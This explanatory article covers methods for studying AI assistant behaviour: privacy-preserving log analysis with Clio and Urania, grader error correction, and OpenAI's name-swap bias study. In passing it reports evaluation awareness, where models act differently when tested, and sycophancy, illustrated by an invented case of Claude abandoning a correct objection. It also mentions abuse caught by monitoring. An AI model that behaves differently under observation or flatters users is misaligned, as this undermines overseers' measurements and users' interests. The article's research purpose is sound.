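# Combining privacy-preserving analysis of AI conversation logs with controlled tests of model behavior

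## Why conversation logs and controlled tests need each other

Companies that run AI chat assistants study how their models behave in conversation logs and in controlled tests. A conversation log is a record of what users and a deployed model wrote to each other. In a controlled test, researchers set the model's input and vary one thing at a time. Since 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published studies that combine logs and tests. Users bring sensitive personal and business matters to these assistants, so the researchers also had to find ways to learn from logs while people read few or none of them.

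Researchers usually prompt a language model to read each conversation and label or score it, for instance for whether the assistant gave in to a user who was wrong. A model used this way is called a grader, though some sources write "classifier" or "AI judge". A behavior's prevalence is the share of conversations, or of single turns, in which it occurs. Researchers who do not yet know what they are looking for can use a tool such as Clio, which Anthropic built to group private conversations and describe each group in a short model-written text called a cluster summary.

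### What each can show

Logs can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio* that benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) cover only the issues that testers think to look for. Logs also show how often a fault occurs, which helps developers decide what to fix first.

Logs are weaker evidence about causes, because nobody assigns users to conditions. Suppose a model agrees with its users more readily in conversations about relationships than in conversations about tax. The topic may be responsible, but people who ask about relationships may also write longer messages, give only their own side or argue back more often. Comparisons over time have the same weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among conversations users had rated, those in which Claude might distort a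 user's beliefs, values or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models. A shift in topics cannot fully explain it, since the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. But the researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, whether different people were now sending ratings, or whether users had grown more willing to disclose their troubles, and they attributed the rise to no single cause.

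An experiment can separate such explanations. Its basic unit is often the prefix, the part of a conversation up to the point where the model must answer. If researchers give two models the same prefix, the users and their moods are the same for both, so any difference in the answers comes from the models or from chance in how a model picks its words. Researchers can account for chance by repeating the test. They can also keep the model the same and change one detail of the prefix. If several things vary at once, however, the experiment can't show which of them caused a difference. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found an improvement in new Claude models over older ones, but it did not attribute the improvement to the new training data, because many things change from one model to the next and it had no comparison model trained without that data.

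The weakness of controlled tests is their inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists three faults of the usual test suites: they may be too narrow, they often use prompts chosen because they cause failures, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and act differently (a problem called evaluation awareness). The failure rate on prompts chosen this way doesn't measure how common the failure is in real use. When Sharma and colleagues followed up their log study with an experiment, they generated thousands of artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to bring out the behavior. This was a sensible way to get enough cases to study, but, as they acknowledge, it made the set unrepresentative of realistic use.

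### Two sequences, and when a finding counts as confirmed

Researchers can start with either logs or tests. When they start with logs, they notice a pattern in real use, guess what triggers it, and build test inputs with and without the suspected trigger. The results show whether the model really behaves that way and under what conditions. But if the inputs leave out whatever mattered in the original conversations, the test will miss the problem, and it will continue in real use.

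When researchers go from tests to logs, they start with a behavior that appeared in the laboratory, often under contrived conditions. They write a grader prompt for it and search real conversations to learn whether, and how often, it happens outside the laboratory. The search can miss everyday versions of the behavior if the grader prompt describes only the laboratory version.

Both sequences depend on the statistical distinction between exploratory work, which finds a hypothesis, and confirmatory work, which tests it on separate data. Keeping the two separate matters a good deal with logs because they offer so many comparisons. Clio can produce thousands of clusters from one dataset. An analyst who compares 2,000 clusters with the average and flags every difference that chance would produce only 5% of the time will collect about 100 "findings" even if the clusters do not differ at all. Rechecking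 these on the same conversations would confirm every one, so the analyst needs new data, such as next month's conversations or a controlled test, to expose the false ones.

The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers file their predictions and statistical tests before they see the outcome. Williams and colleagues are frank about how hard it is to keep intact. On March 6, 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, they registered forecasts of how often the model would misbehave. After the release they improved their method and registered new forecasts on April 20, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. They had hypothesized that their forecasts would beat forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts. The April forecasts did so with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that an advantage this large would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally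 good. The team then discovered a mistake in the rival forecasts. Correcting it improved those forecasts and raised the p-value to 0.047, still under the customary threshold of 0.05. Because they had already seen the outcomes when they made the correction, they write that the final result "should not be described as confirmatory".

### A cluster summary is not a prompt

Privacy protections make it harder to turn findings from conversation logs into controlled tests. Researchers need text to give to a model in an experiment, but a cluster summary only describes what a group of conversations had in common, and the model that writes it is told to leave out anything private. A summary such as "Users ask for reassurance about a partner's messages and the assistant takes their side" is enough to suggest a hypothesis, but it doesn't include a message for the tested model to answer. Tamkin and colleagues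 count this trade-off between privacy and detail among Clio's fundamental limits, and they treat its output as leads that need further validation.

The test inputs therefore have to come from somewhere else. Researchers can write new scenarios from the pattern, or have a model write them. This doesn't expose anyone's conversation, but the scenarios keep only the details of the original conversations that made it into the summary, and they may read like tests.

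Real conversations that users chose to share are another source. On Claude's website, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down sends the conversation to Anthropic. WildChat is a public dataset of conversations between older OpenAI models and users who agreed to publication in exchange for free access. But both sets are self-selected, and Sharma and colleagues warn that rated conversations may over-represent problematic ones.

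Williams and colleagues instead used conversations from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, after software had removed account identifiers and identifying details. These conversations come closest to ordinary use, but they leave out everyone who withheld permission, and the OpenAI team also excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that companies usually cannot share private conversations with outside researchers, so few people outside the company can repeat the work.

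### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a behavior has a prevalence of 0.05%, or one conversation in 2,000. This is realistic, since the severe patterns that Sharma and colleagues measured each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Suppose also that the grader is good, with a sensitivity of 90% (it catches nine in ten true cases) and a false-positive rate of 1% (it wrongly flags one in a hundred conversations without the behavior). In 100,000 conversations, the results would be as follows.

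| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior present | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Behavior absent | about 1,000 | about 98,950 | 99,950 |

Only 45 of roughly 1,045 flags are correct, or about 4%. Reporting the raw flag rate as the prevalence would give 1.04%, about twenty times the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the general pattern and a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s. In the terms used here:

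estimated prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, (1.0445% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) gives back 0.05%. By the same algebra, this grader's raw flag rate overstates the frequency of any behavior rarer than about 9% and understates the frequency of anything more common.

For very rare behaviors, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the true false-positive rate were 0.8% instead of 1%, the same flags would imply a prevalence of 0.27%, more than five times as high. If it were 1.1%, the formula would return a negative number. To estimate the rate, people have to label conversations by hand, and a sample of 1,000 conversations without the behavior leaves a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, six times the prevalence. Private logs make this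 harder because the conversations where human review would help most are the ones staff may not open. Anthropic staff checked their graders by hand on a small set of conversations that users had given permission to review. The correction then holds only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in the private conversations as in the shared ones.

A controlled test largely avoids this problem. On prompts that bring out the behavior 30% of the time, the same grader would correctly flag 27,000 of 100,000 answers and wrongly flag 700, so 97% of its flags would be right. False positives also tend to cancel in a comparison between two conditions, provided the grader is equally error-prone in both. This is a strong practical reason to test a rare pattern from the logs in an experiment, even though the 30% rate doesn't measure how often users meet the behavior.

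### When the count is zero

Sometimes a search of the logs finds no cases. If the true prevalence is p, the chance that n independent conversations contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%, which is very nearly 3/n for large n. Finding no cases in 100,000 conversations therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.003%. Equivalently, Sheahan and Carroll note that at a true rate of roughly 0.003%, a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

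Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for people who summarise such trials, pairs the rule with the question of how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to graders, because the bound of 0.003% assumes a grader that misses nothing. The bound is 0.0033% if the grader's sensitivity is 90%, and 0.015% if it is 20%. A grader that cannot recognise the behavior gives no bound. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders that check AI agents handling customer transactions, reports graders that caught only around a fifth of the known types of fault, and concludes that a near-zero flag rate from such a grader is uninformative about the true prevalence.

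The grader from the earlier example would raise about 1,000 flags in 100,000 conversations even if the behavior never occurred, so "no case" has to mean that a person or a second procedure examined the flags and rejected them all. The conversations must also be independent. If a few heavy users account for many of them, the sample provides less evidence than the same number of independent conversations would.

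Williams and colleagues also arrive at a threshold close to 0.003%, using a stricter calculation on a larger sample. For their roughly 700,000 items, the rule of three would give 0.0004%. But they were looking for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had described yet, and they assumed their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% risk of missing any of them. To meet these conditions, a behavior has to occur about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, a rate of 0.0029%.

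Small bounds can still allow many cases. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an illustrative volume for a chatbot, and 0.003% of that is 3,000 conversations. Random samples stop being useful for rarer and more serious failures, because something that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Clio doesn't help with these failures either, since it reports only patterns that many conversations share. To find such a failure before users do, researchers have to guess what circumstances would produce it and construct them in a test.

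## How Clio turns private conversations into patterns

Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", uses language models to read private conversations. Tamkin and colleagues described the system in December 2024, and Anthropic has called it Anthropic Insights since August 2026. One model summarises each conversation, a standard algorithm groups similar summaries, and another model describes each group. Analysts see only the descriptions and some counts.

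An invented conversation illustrates what goes missing. Marta owns a bakery in Uppsala called the Copper Whisk. She pastes in her lease and a letter from her landlord raising the rent by 18%, and asks Claude to write a reply saying that the lease forbids this. Claude points out that the lease allows the increase. Marta insists, and Claude drops its objection and writes the reply. This conversation would interest anyone who studies sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests).

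### From one conversation to a cluster

Clio starts from a sample of conversations, which Tamkin and colleagues drew in one of two ways. In one, they picked conversations at random, so long and short ones were equally likely to be included. In the other, used for some analyses, they picked Claude's answers at random and kept one entry per conversation, which gives long conversations more weight. The choice matters for behavior that develops over many turns. If Claude gives way mostly in long arguments, for example, sampling by answers will make this look more common than sampling by conversations would.

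Clio then extracts facets, which are single attributes of a conversation. A program can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, a model reads the conversation and answers a question about it. Tamkin and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, and asked it, for instance, what the user's overall request was. They told it to answer in at most two sentences, without names, places or other proper nouns. In Marta's case it might write that the user wanted a reply to a landlord disputing a rent increase on business premises. Clio would also record that the conversation was in English and that she sent two messages, but the analyst would not see any of these facets at this stage.

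Next, an embedding model turns each written answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into k groups. It begins with k provisional centres, assigns every list to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Marta's request would probably end up among other letters about rent. In a large dataset, k can run into the thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because people who run many coordinated accounts could use them to work out how much traffic they could produce before it formed its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues note that conversations lie on a continuum, which makes the borders between clusters partly arbitrary.

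A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It compares 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster with 50 from just outside it to identify what sets the cluster apart. It never receives the conversations. Marta's cluster might get the title "Draft letters disputing rent increases and lease terms". The title and description are the first text an analyst can read, and they describe perhaps several hundred people.

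Thousands of titles are hard to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It groups the titles into neighborhoods of about 40, small enough to fit into a model's input, and the model proposes broader categories for each neighborhood. Clio then merges duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to one of those that remain, and renames each category to fit the clusters assigned to it. The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor at each level, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and ten at the top has about 100 in the middle. Marta's cluster might sit under "Write correspondence about housing and property", within "Assist with legal and administrative tasks".

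Analysts explore the result as a tree or as a map with similar clusters close together. They can color the map by another facet, such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused, and see how a cluster has grown or shrunk over time. An analyst who clicks on Marta's cluster might learn that it holds 400 conversations, most of them in English. Only employees with an authorized need, such as those who enforce Anthropic's usage rules, can open individual conversations from a cluster. Employees have no access to the raw text for research, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*.

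By this stage, Claude's retreat over the lease is no longer visible, because the facet recorded only what Marta asked for. Clio can find topics that nobody expected, but to find cases like this one, researchers have to include a question about the assistant's behavior before the run, such as whether it withdrew a correct statement after the user objected.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 at 2024 prices. Of this, $45 pays for the small model to read the conversations, assuming they average 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure text). Asking a further question that required a separate reading would cost about as much again.

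### Four layers of privacy protection

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include anything that could identify a small group or organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. By this standard, "the Copper Whisk" is private even without Marta's name.

To protect privacy, Clio first instructs a model to leave private details out of each conversation summary. After clustering, Clio discards any cluster with fewer than a minimum number of conversations or separate accounts, so one person who writes about the same subject 500 times doesn't produce a visible cluster. The model that describes the remaining clusters is also instructed to omit private details. Finally, an auditing model rates each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that fail. A rating of 3, for text that might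 narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, passes.

To measure the effect, the researchers ran the auditor at several stages of an analysis of 5,000 conversations. It rated about 10% of the raw conversations 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the conversation summaries. Almost all cluster descriptions received a 5, and the rest received a 4.

This is encouraging, but the last figure rests on fewer than 5,000 observations, because each observation at that stage is a cluster of conversations. If the clusters held about 100 conversations each, as the paper's cost estimate assumes, there were only about 50 descriptions to check. By the rule of three, finding no failures among 50 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

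The auditor was both the last safeguard and the measuring instrument, so any kind of private detail it couldn't recognise would have been neither filtered out nor counted. Tamkin and colleagues tested it separately on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which had fictional private details inserted, and it classified 98% correctly. They still list correlated failures as a risk. The four layers multiply their protection only if they fail independently, and three of them rely on Claude models to judge what is private.

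### Why Clio has no formal guarantee

Computer scientists have formal standards for privacy. A dataset is k-anonymous if each person in it shares their identifying attributes with at least k − 1 others. Differential privacy, a stricter standard, limits how far any single record can influence what an organisation publishes. Let x be a dataset that contains Marta's conversation and x′ the same dataset without it. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs E,

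Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

and the inequality also holds with x and x′ exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, Marta's conversation can make any published result at most about 11% more likely. A reader of the results then learns almost nothing about whether she was in the data or what she wrote.

Organisations usually meet this standard by adding random noise to counts, but Clio's main output is prose. Tamkin and colleagues write that such rich descriptions make either standard difficult to apply. The model that describes Marta's cluster reads up to 50 summaries. If one of them contained a striking detail, the model might repeat it, and nobody can calculate how likely that is. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) loosely compare Clio's protection to k-anonymity, but point out that it depends on how well a particular language model follows instructions, which may change with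 the next version. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report in *CLIOPATRA* that they extracted private details from a local copy of Clio.

Liu and colleagues at Google Research designed *Urania*, an alternative to Clio, to satisfy differential privacy from end to end. It groups conversations using a version of k-means that adds noise to the cluster centres. It then adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters that fall below a threshold. A language model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of around 200. The system counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones. Another model writes the cluster summary from these keywords alone. Because this model never receives a conversation or a conversation summary, the privacy guarantee holds even if it fails to follow every instruction about privacy.

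The drawback is a loss of detail. Marta's cluster might come out as "landlord", "rent", "lease" and "letter", which is enough to identify the topic, but a peculiar way of answering would appear only if the list had a word for it. Researchers would have even less detail than a Clio summary provides for turning a pattern into a controlled test.

### How well Clio recovers topics

Anthropic's researchers could check Clio's accuracy by hand only on small samples, so they also made artificial conversations whose topics they knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude produce narrower subjects, opening messages and replies. The resulting 19,476 transcripts were spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them without help, and the researchers then had it assign each cluster to one of the 20 original categories. They made a second set of conversations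 from inappropriate or unethical subjects, such as drug manufacturing.

| Check by Tamkin and colleagues | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries, read by people | 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
| Cluster membership, read by people | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | about 3% did not clearly belong |
| Recovery of ordinary topics | 19,476 synthetic transcripts | 94% correct (guessing: 5%) |
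| Recovery of concerning topics | 19,488 synthetic transcripts | 84% correct |

The results for ordinary topics varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. Tamkin and colleagues offer several explanations for the drop on concerning topics. Some of their 18 categories overlapped, and Claude was evasive about such material both when it wrote the test conversations and when it summarised them. This evasiveness is a problem for safety work, where concerning conversations matter most.

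The test was easier than real use because Clio received the correct list of categories for the final step. When it had to create its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many conversations about geopolitics into a category for explaining complex topics and solving technology problems. The test transcripts were also simpler than real conversations, since Claude wrote each one to fit a single subject. Among the real conversations, the summaries failed mainly on long ones covering several topics, where the model omitted some requests.

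### Topics are easier than behavior

None of these checks tested whether Clio can correctly identify how the assistant behaved. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which includes guidance for outsiders who use the tool, states that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply to facets that describe a conversation's topic. Nobody validated facets that judge the model's behavior or the user's emotional state, and the appendix tells readers not to cite the figures in support of them.

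Behavior is probably harder to identify than topic. Nearly every sentence in Marta's conversation shows that it is about a lease, but Claude may back down in only one. To recognise that as a mistake, the reading model has to work out who was right about the lease, and if it comes from the same family as the model it is checking, it may misread the same clause in the same way. A 6% error rate barely changes a chart of 20 large topics, but for a rare behavior, false positives would outnumber the real cases.

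The wording of a question can also create a false pattern. If the model has to say what the assistant did wrong and can't answer "nothing", it will find some fault, however small, in every conversation. Anthropic's guidance gives the made-up example of a facet about users' attitudes to running. The model might read a request for book recommendations and conclude that the user dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. The remedy is to offer an explicit "nothing notable" option or to select the relevant conversations with a separate classifier first.

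Cluster descriptions also tend to exaggerate. The prompts that Tamkin and colleagues published tell the model not to hesitate to name harmful topics and, when it builds the hierarchy, to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior. This helps a safety team that would rather see a false alarm than miss a real problem. But Anthropic warns that a conversation in which Claude simply agreed with the user may be labeled "uncritical sycophancy", and ordinary legal guidance may be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice". A researcher who trusted such a label could spend weeks designing a test for a problem that hardly exists.

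The size of a cluster doesn't measure prevalence either. Small differences in how the model words its summaries can split one behavior across several clusters, and two runs on the same data produce different groupings. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude's website cover several topics. To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends facets with fixed answers, such as yes or no, which Clio only has to count. The clusters of written summaries can then show what kinds of conversations were marked "yes".

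Anthropic explained in August 2026 that a badly phrased question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that this is hard to notice because nobody can open the conversations to check. Its teams rewrite their questions many times over several weeks. Researchers can also test a question on WildChat, the public dataset, and compare the answers with the text of the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude conversations.

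### A different version for safety work

Anthropic also uses Clio to find people who break its rules, with fewer privacy protections. These safety runs skip the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit of the cluster descriptions. Only a small number of authorized employees may see the results, which they can trace back to individual accounts. Anthropic drops the minimums because they hide clusters that come from only a few accounts, and a few accounts may be responsible for serious abuse.

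In September 2024, a Clio safety run uncovered a network of automated accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, and the coordination became visible only when Clio grouped the conversations together. Anthropic removed the accounts after staff investigated. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to get Claude to engage in sexual role-play. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio clusters alone, because some people in a suspicious cluster may have done nothing wrong.

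Anthropic also used Clio to monitor a new capability after its release. In October 2024 the company launched a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. It had tested the feature for risks beforehand but expected to have missed some. After the launch, Claude picked out conversations in which it was operating a computer, and Clio clustered a large sample of them. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the safety team used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. This illustrates how such monitoring can work, but they don't report which problems it found or how many the earlier tests had missed, so there is little evidence of its effectiveness.

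For the 2024 US elections, Claude first answered a yes-or-no question about whether each conversation concerned US politics or voting, and Clio clustered those that did. Most of the activity Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

### Disagreements that suggest a test

The most useful example for linking logs to experiments compares Clio's results with those of Anthropic's safety classifiers, the automatic systems that flag harmful conversations. A Claude model gave each of 500,000 conversations from two weeks in the autumn of 2024 a "concern score" from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (extremely concerning). The researchers then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation across clusters was r = 0.71, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship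 and 0 is no linear relationship.

The two measures broadly agree, but a correlation of 0.71 allows for many errors, because one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Averages can also hide disagreement within a cluster, since the classifiers might flag the right number of conversations but pick the wrong ones.

The researchers were more interested in the clusters where the two measures differed. The classifiers often flagged people asking for advice on their own résumés, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics. But they often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

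A divergence doesn't show which measure is wrong. Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as correct for this comparison and supported that choice with a check on 200 conversations, in which the model's scores and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.84. Rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order the conversations, so it can be high even if one rater is consistently more severe. The 31% is also hard to interpret, because a cluster with an alarming title may contain harmless conversations that the classifiers were right not to flag. Even when a classifier missed a harmful request, Claude may have refused it.

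The divergent clusters yield testable hypotheses. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that résumés set off the classifiers because they are full of personal details, which also appear when someone is trying to track or target another person. An experimenter could write a set of artificial résumés, remove the names and addresses from a copy of each, and compare how often the classifiers flag the two versions. If the rates are the same, the explanation is wrong. For the translation problem, the experimenter could request the same explicit passage once as new writing and once as a translation. Neither test needs anything from a private conversation. The logs make the errors plausible, but the paper reports no such experiments, so the causes remain guesses.

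### What Clio cannot establish

A behavior can be present even when no worrying cluster appears. Tamkin and colleagues say this, citing imperfections in the pipeline and the possibility that people disguise what they are doing. The summarizing model can invent details, misunderstand slang or miss sarcasm, and a cluster title can be too general to reveal an important subgroup. Inspecting the clusters therefore can't give an upper bound on how common a behavior is.

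Rare behaviors disappear when Clio groups conversations into clusters and describes what each cluster has in common. Suppose Claude does something alarming in one conversation in 10,000. A sample of 100,000 would contain about ten cases. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so if the ten cases concern different subjects, they will be scattered among ten clusters of ordinary conversations. The model that writes a cluster's description is given 50 summaries and describes what they share, so it will leave out the odd one. Even if all ten cases ended up together, their cluster might be dropped for being too small. Anthropic now merges some of these small clusters with others, which keeps the conversations in the data but mixes unrelated activities under one title.

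Clio also cannot show what people intend. A request for security code may come from someone defending a network or someone planning to attack it, and a user with bad intentions can split a task among several AI models so that each receives only a harmless piece. The logs don't show what happened after a conversation, such as whether Marta sent the letter and damaged her relationship with the landlord.

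## Name bias in ChatGPT: changing one detail in real requests

A Clio analyst who notices a suspicious pattern has only a description of it and no messages to use in an experiment. In October 2024, two months before Anthropic described Clio, OpenAI researchers published *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou et al.), which tested whether ChatGPT answers the same request differently when the user's name suggests a different gender or race. They ran the experiment on actual private ChatGPT requests and had a language model report only the overall results.

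"First-person fairness" means fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Earlier research on bias in AI mostly concerned third parties, such as job applicants whose résumés an employer screens with software. People who use ChatGPT are more likely to ask for help with their own résumé or for a story to pass the time. They often give their names, for instance when they want an email drafted, and ChatGPT's Memory feature can carry a name over into later conversations.

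### One request under two names

The researchers put a name into the system message, the background text that a model receives along with a request. They generated answers to the same request under different names, and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, compared the answers. Marta, the invented bakery owner from the Clio example, would have her lease question answered once under the name Marta and once under the name Martin. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that the research team received trends from GPT-4o but not the underlying chats.

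Statisticians call this a counterfactual comparison because it shows what would have happened if one thing had been different. Comparing the answers that real women and men received would not show this, since they may ask for different things. Suppose ChatGPT uses simple language in 60% of its stories and 20% of its answers about programming, whatever the user's name. If 70% of women's requests and 30% of men's are for stories, and the rest are about programming, women will get simple language 48% of the time and men 32%. This gap of 16 percentage points comes entirely from the requests. When ChatGPT answers each request under both a woman's name and a man's name, the mix of requests is the same for both and the gap disappears.

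A chatbot's wording varies from one attempt to the next, so a difference between two answers is still weak evidence that the name mattered. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user types "hi", and GPT-4o-mini, a small model, asks Jack how it's going and asks Jill how her day is going. It might have greeted Jack differently on a second attempt. Researchers can attribute the difference to the name only if the answers differ in the same direction over many requests.

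The edited conversation also has to be believable. If Marta's lease names her as the tenant, changing her profile name to Martin contradicts the lease, and ChatGPT may treat the user as someone acting for her. If she mentions that she is a mother, both versions contain the same strong clue to her gender, so the swap would probably understate the effect of gender.

### Separating stereotypes from chance

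The researchers did not tell GPT-4o which answer belonged to which name. For gender, it judged whether the pair would show a harmful stereotype if the first answer had gone to a woman and the second to a man, and whether it would do so the other way round. The score for a pair is then:

stereotype score = probability of a harmful stereotype with the names as they were − probability with the names reversed

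For example, when a user asks about careers in medicine, one answer might suggest nursing and the other surgery. The score is positive if the nursing answer went to the woman and negative if it went to the man. When names have no influence, the two cases are equally common and the average score is zero.

The grader doesn't see the names, so its false alarms should fall about equally on both sides, and the subtraction removes most of them. The subtraction can't correct for stereotypes the grader misses, which pull the score towards zero.

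The subtraction doesn't remove random error, so the study needed a lot of data. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about 100,000 pairs of answers, even if the grader makes no mistakes. Doing this separately for each of the study's 66 kinds of task would take more than six million pairs. Eloundou and colleagues used millions of real requests to test six OpenAI models. The names they used were associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White).

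### Finding differences that nobody listed

Eloundou and colleagues had the language model list possible differences between the answers, because a stereotype score doesn't show how answers differ and a list written in advance would include only differences the researchers had thought of. For each task, the model read samples of answers written for two groups and proposed features that might distinguish them, such as a friendlier tone. It merged duplicates, then checked a larger set of answers for each remaining feature. The researchers used a statistical test to find the features that were significantly more common in answers to one group, and the model rated whether these reflected a harmful stereotype.

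The language model also helped sort requests into common tasks, such as writing a story, and group these tasks into nine domains, including education, employment and entertainment. Without this step, the overall average could hide a bias confined to one kind of request. But as with Clio's thousands of clusters, testing many features in each of 66 tasks will produce some differences by chance unless the significance threshold is much stricter than the usual 5%.

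Across all tasks, the grading model detected occasional differences in tone, language complexity and amount of detail. Stories written for users with female-sounding names had a female main character more often than stories written for users with male-sounding names. OpenAI notes that some users might welcome this and others might not. The experiment can show that the name changes the story, but whether the change is harmful is a value judgment. The researchers left that judgment to the grader's instructions and checked it against human opinion.

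### What the 2024 study found

ChatGPT's answers were equally good, and its rates of factual error were consistent, whichever group the name suggested. Names led to answers that GPT-4o rated as harmfully stereotyped in around 0.1% of cases overall, though the rate reached about 1% in some domains on older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model named in OpenAI's results, had the most bias, and the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o-mini, the average over all domains and tasks was under one in 1,000.

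Long, open-ended answers were more likely to contain a stereotype, and "Write a story" produced them more often than any other prompt tested. This is plausible, since a story requires the model to invent characters and give them jobs and families, which a factual question does not. Eloundou and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good answers, significantly reduced the biases.

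OpenAI also reports that less than 1% of the differences caused by names reflected a harmful stereotype. This percentage covers only answers that changed with the name, while the 0.1% figure covers all cases. Readers who confuse the two could overstate the frequency of stereotypes by up to a factor of ten.

These rates describe models from 2024 and earlier, which OpenAI has since replaced. A rate of 0.1% was low enough that hardly any individual user would notice a pattern, and far too low to measure with a small set of invented prompts. So the researchers needed the logs to show how rarely ordinary requests brought out this bias.

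### Checking the grader on public chats

Because people could not read the private chats to check GPT-4o's judgments, the researchers repeated the name swap on public conversations and had both GPT-4o and human raters judge the answers. They could also print examples from the public chats, including one in which GPT-3.5 answered the same request from a hypothetical John and a hypothetical Amanda.

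GPT-4o agreed with the human raters on gender stereotypes more than 90% of the time. Agreement was lower for racial and ethnic stereotypes. OpenAI acknowledges that both the grader's accuracy and the definition of a harmful stereotype need more work.

An agreement rate is hard to interpret unless we know what share of the rated pairs contained a stereotype. If 5% did, a grader that always answered "no" would agree with people 95% of the time and miss every stereotype. Measuring sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately would be more informative.

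The weaker agreement on race complicates one of the study's main comparisons, in which GPT-4o detected fewer harmful racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes. ChatGPT may have produced fewer racial stereotypes, or GPT-4o may have missed more of them. If GPT-4o caught 90% of gender stereotypes and only 30% of racial ones, it would detect three times as many gender stereotypes even if both were equally common. The results for race are therefore much weaker evidence of fairness than the results for gender.

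Good agreement on public chats may not carry over to private ones. People who know that others may read their conversations probably leave out medical problems and family quarrels, and a grader may be worse at detecting stereotypes in those subjects. Researchers could reduce this gap by choosing public chats that match the private ones in topic and length, or by asking some users to let people read their private chats.

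### What a name can and cannot represent

The experiment measures how ChatGPT reacts to a name, which is only part of how it treats a group of people. Names are imperfect signs of gender and race, and they can also suggest age or social class. If the names chosen for one group sounded older, an effect of age could look like an effect of race. Using many names per group helps, unless they all share the same unwanted association. The study used common US names, treated gender as binary and dealt mainly with conversations in English, so it provides little evidence about a user called Oluwaseun who writes in Yoruba.

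Real users also reveal who they are through spelling, dialect and the things they mention. The name swap holds these clues constant, so the causal claim about names is sound, but the test misses any bias the other clues trigger. A study could find no effect of names while ChatGPT still gave worse answers to people who write in a particular dialect. Researchers could test for this by writing the same request in two dialects, although changing the dialect without changing the meaning is harder than swapping a name.

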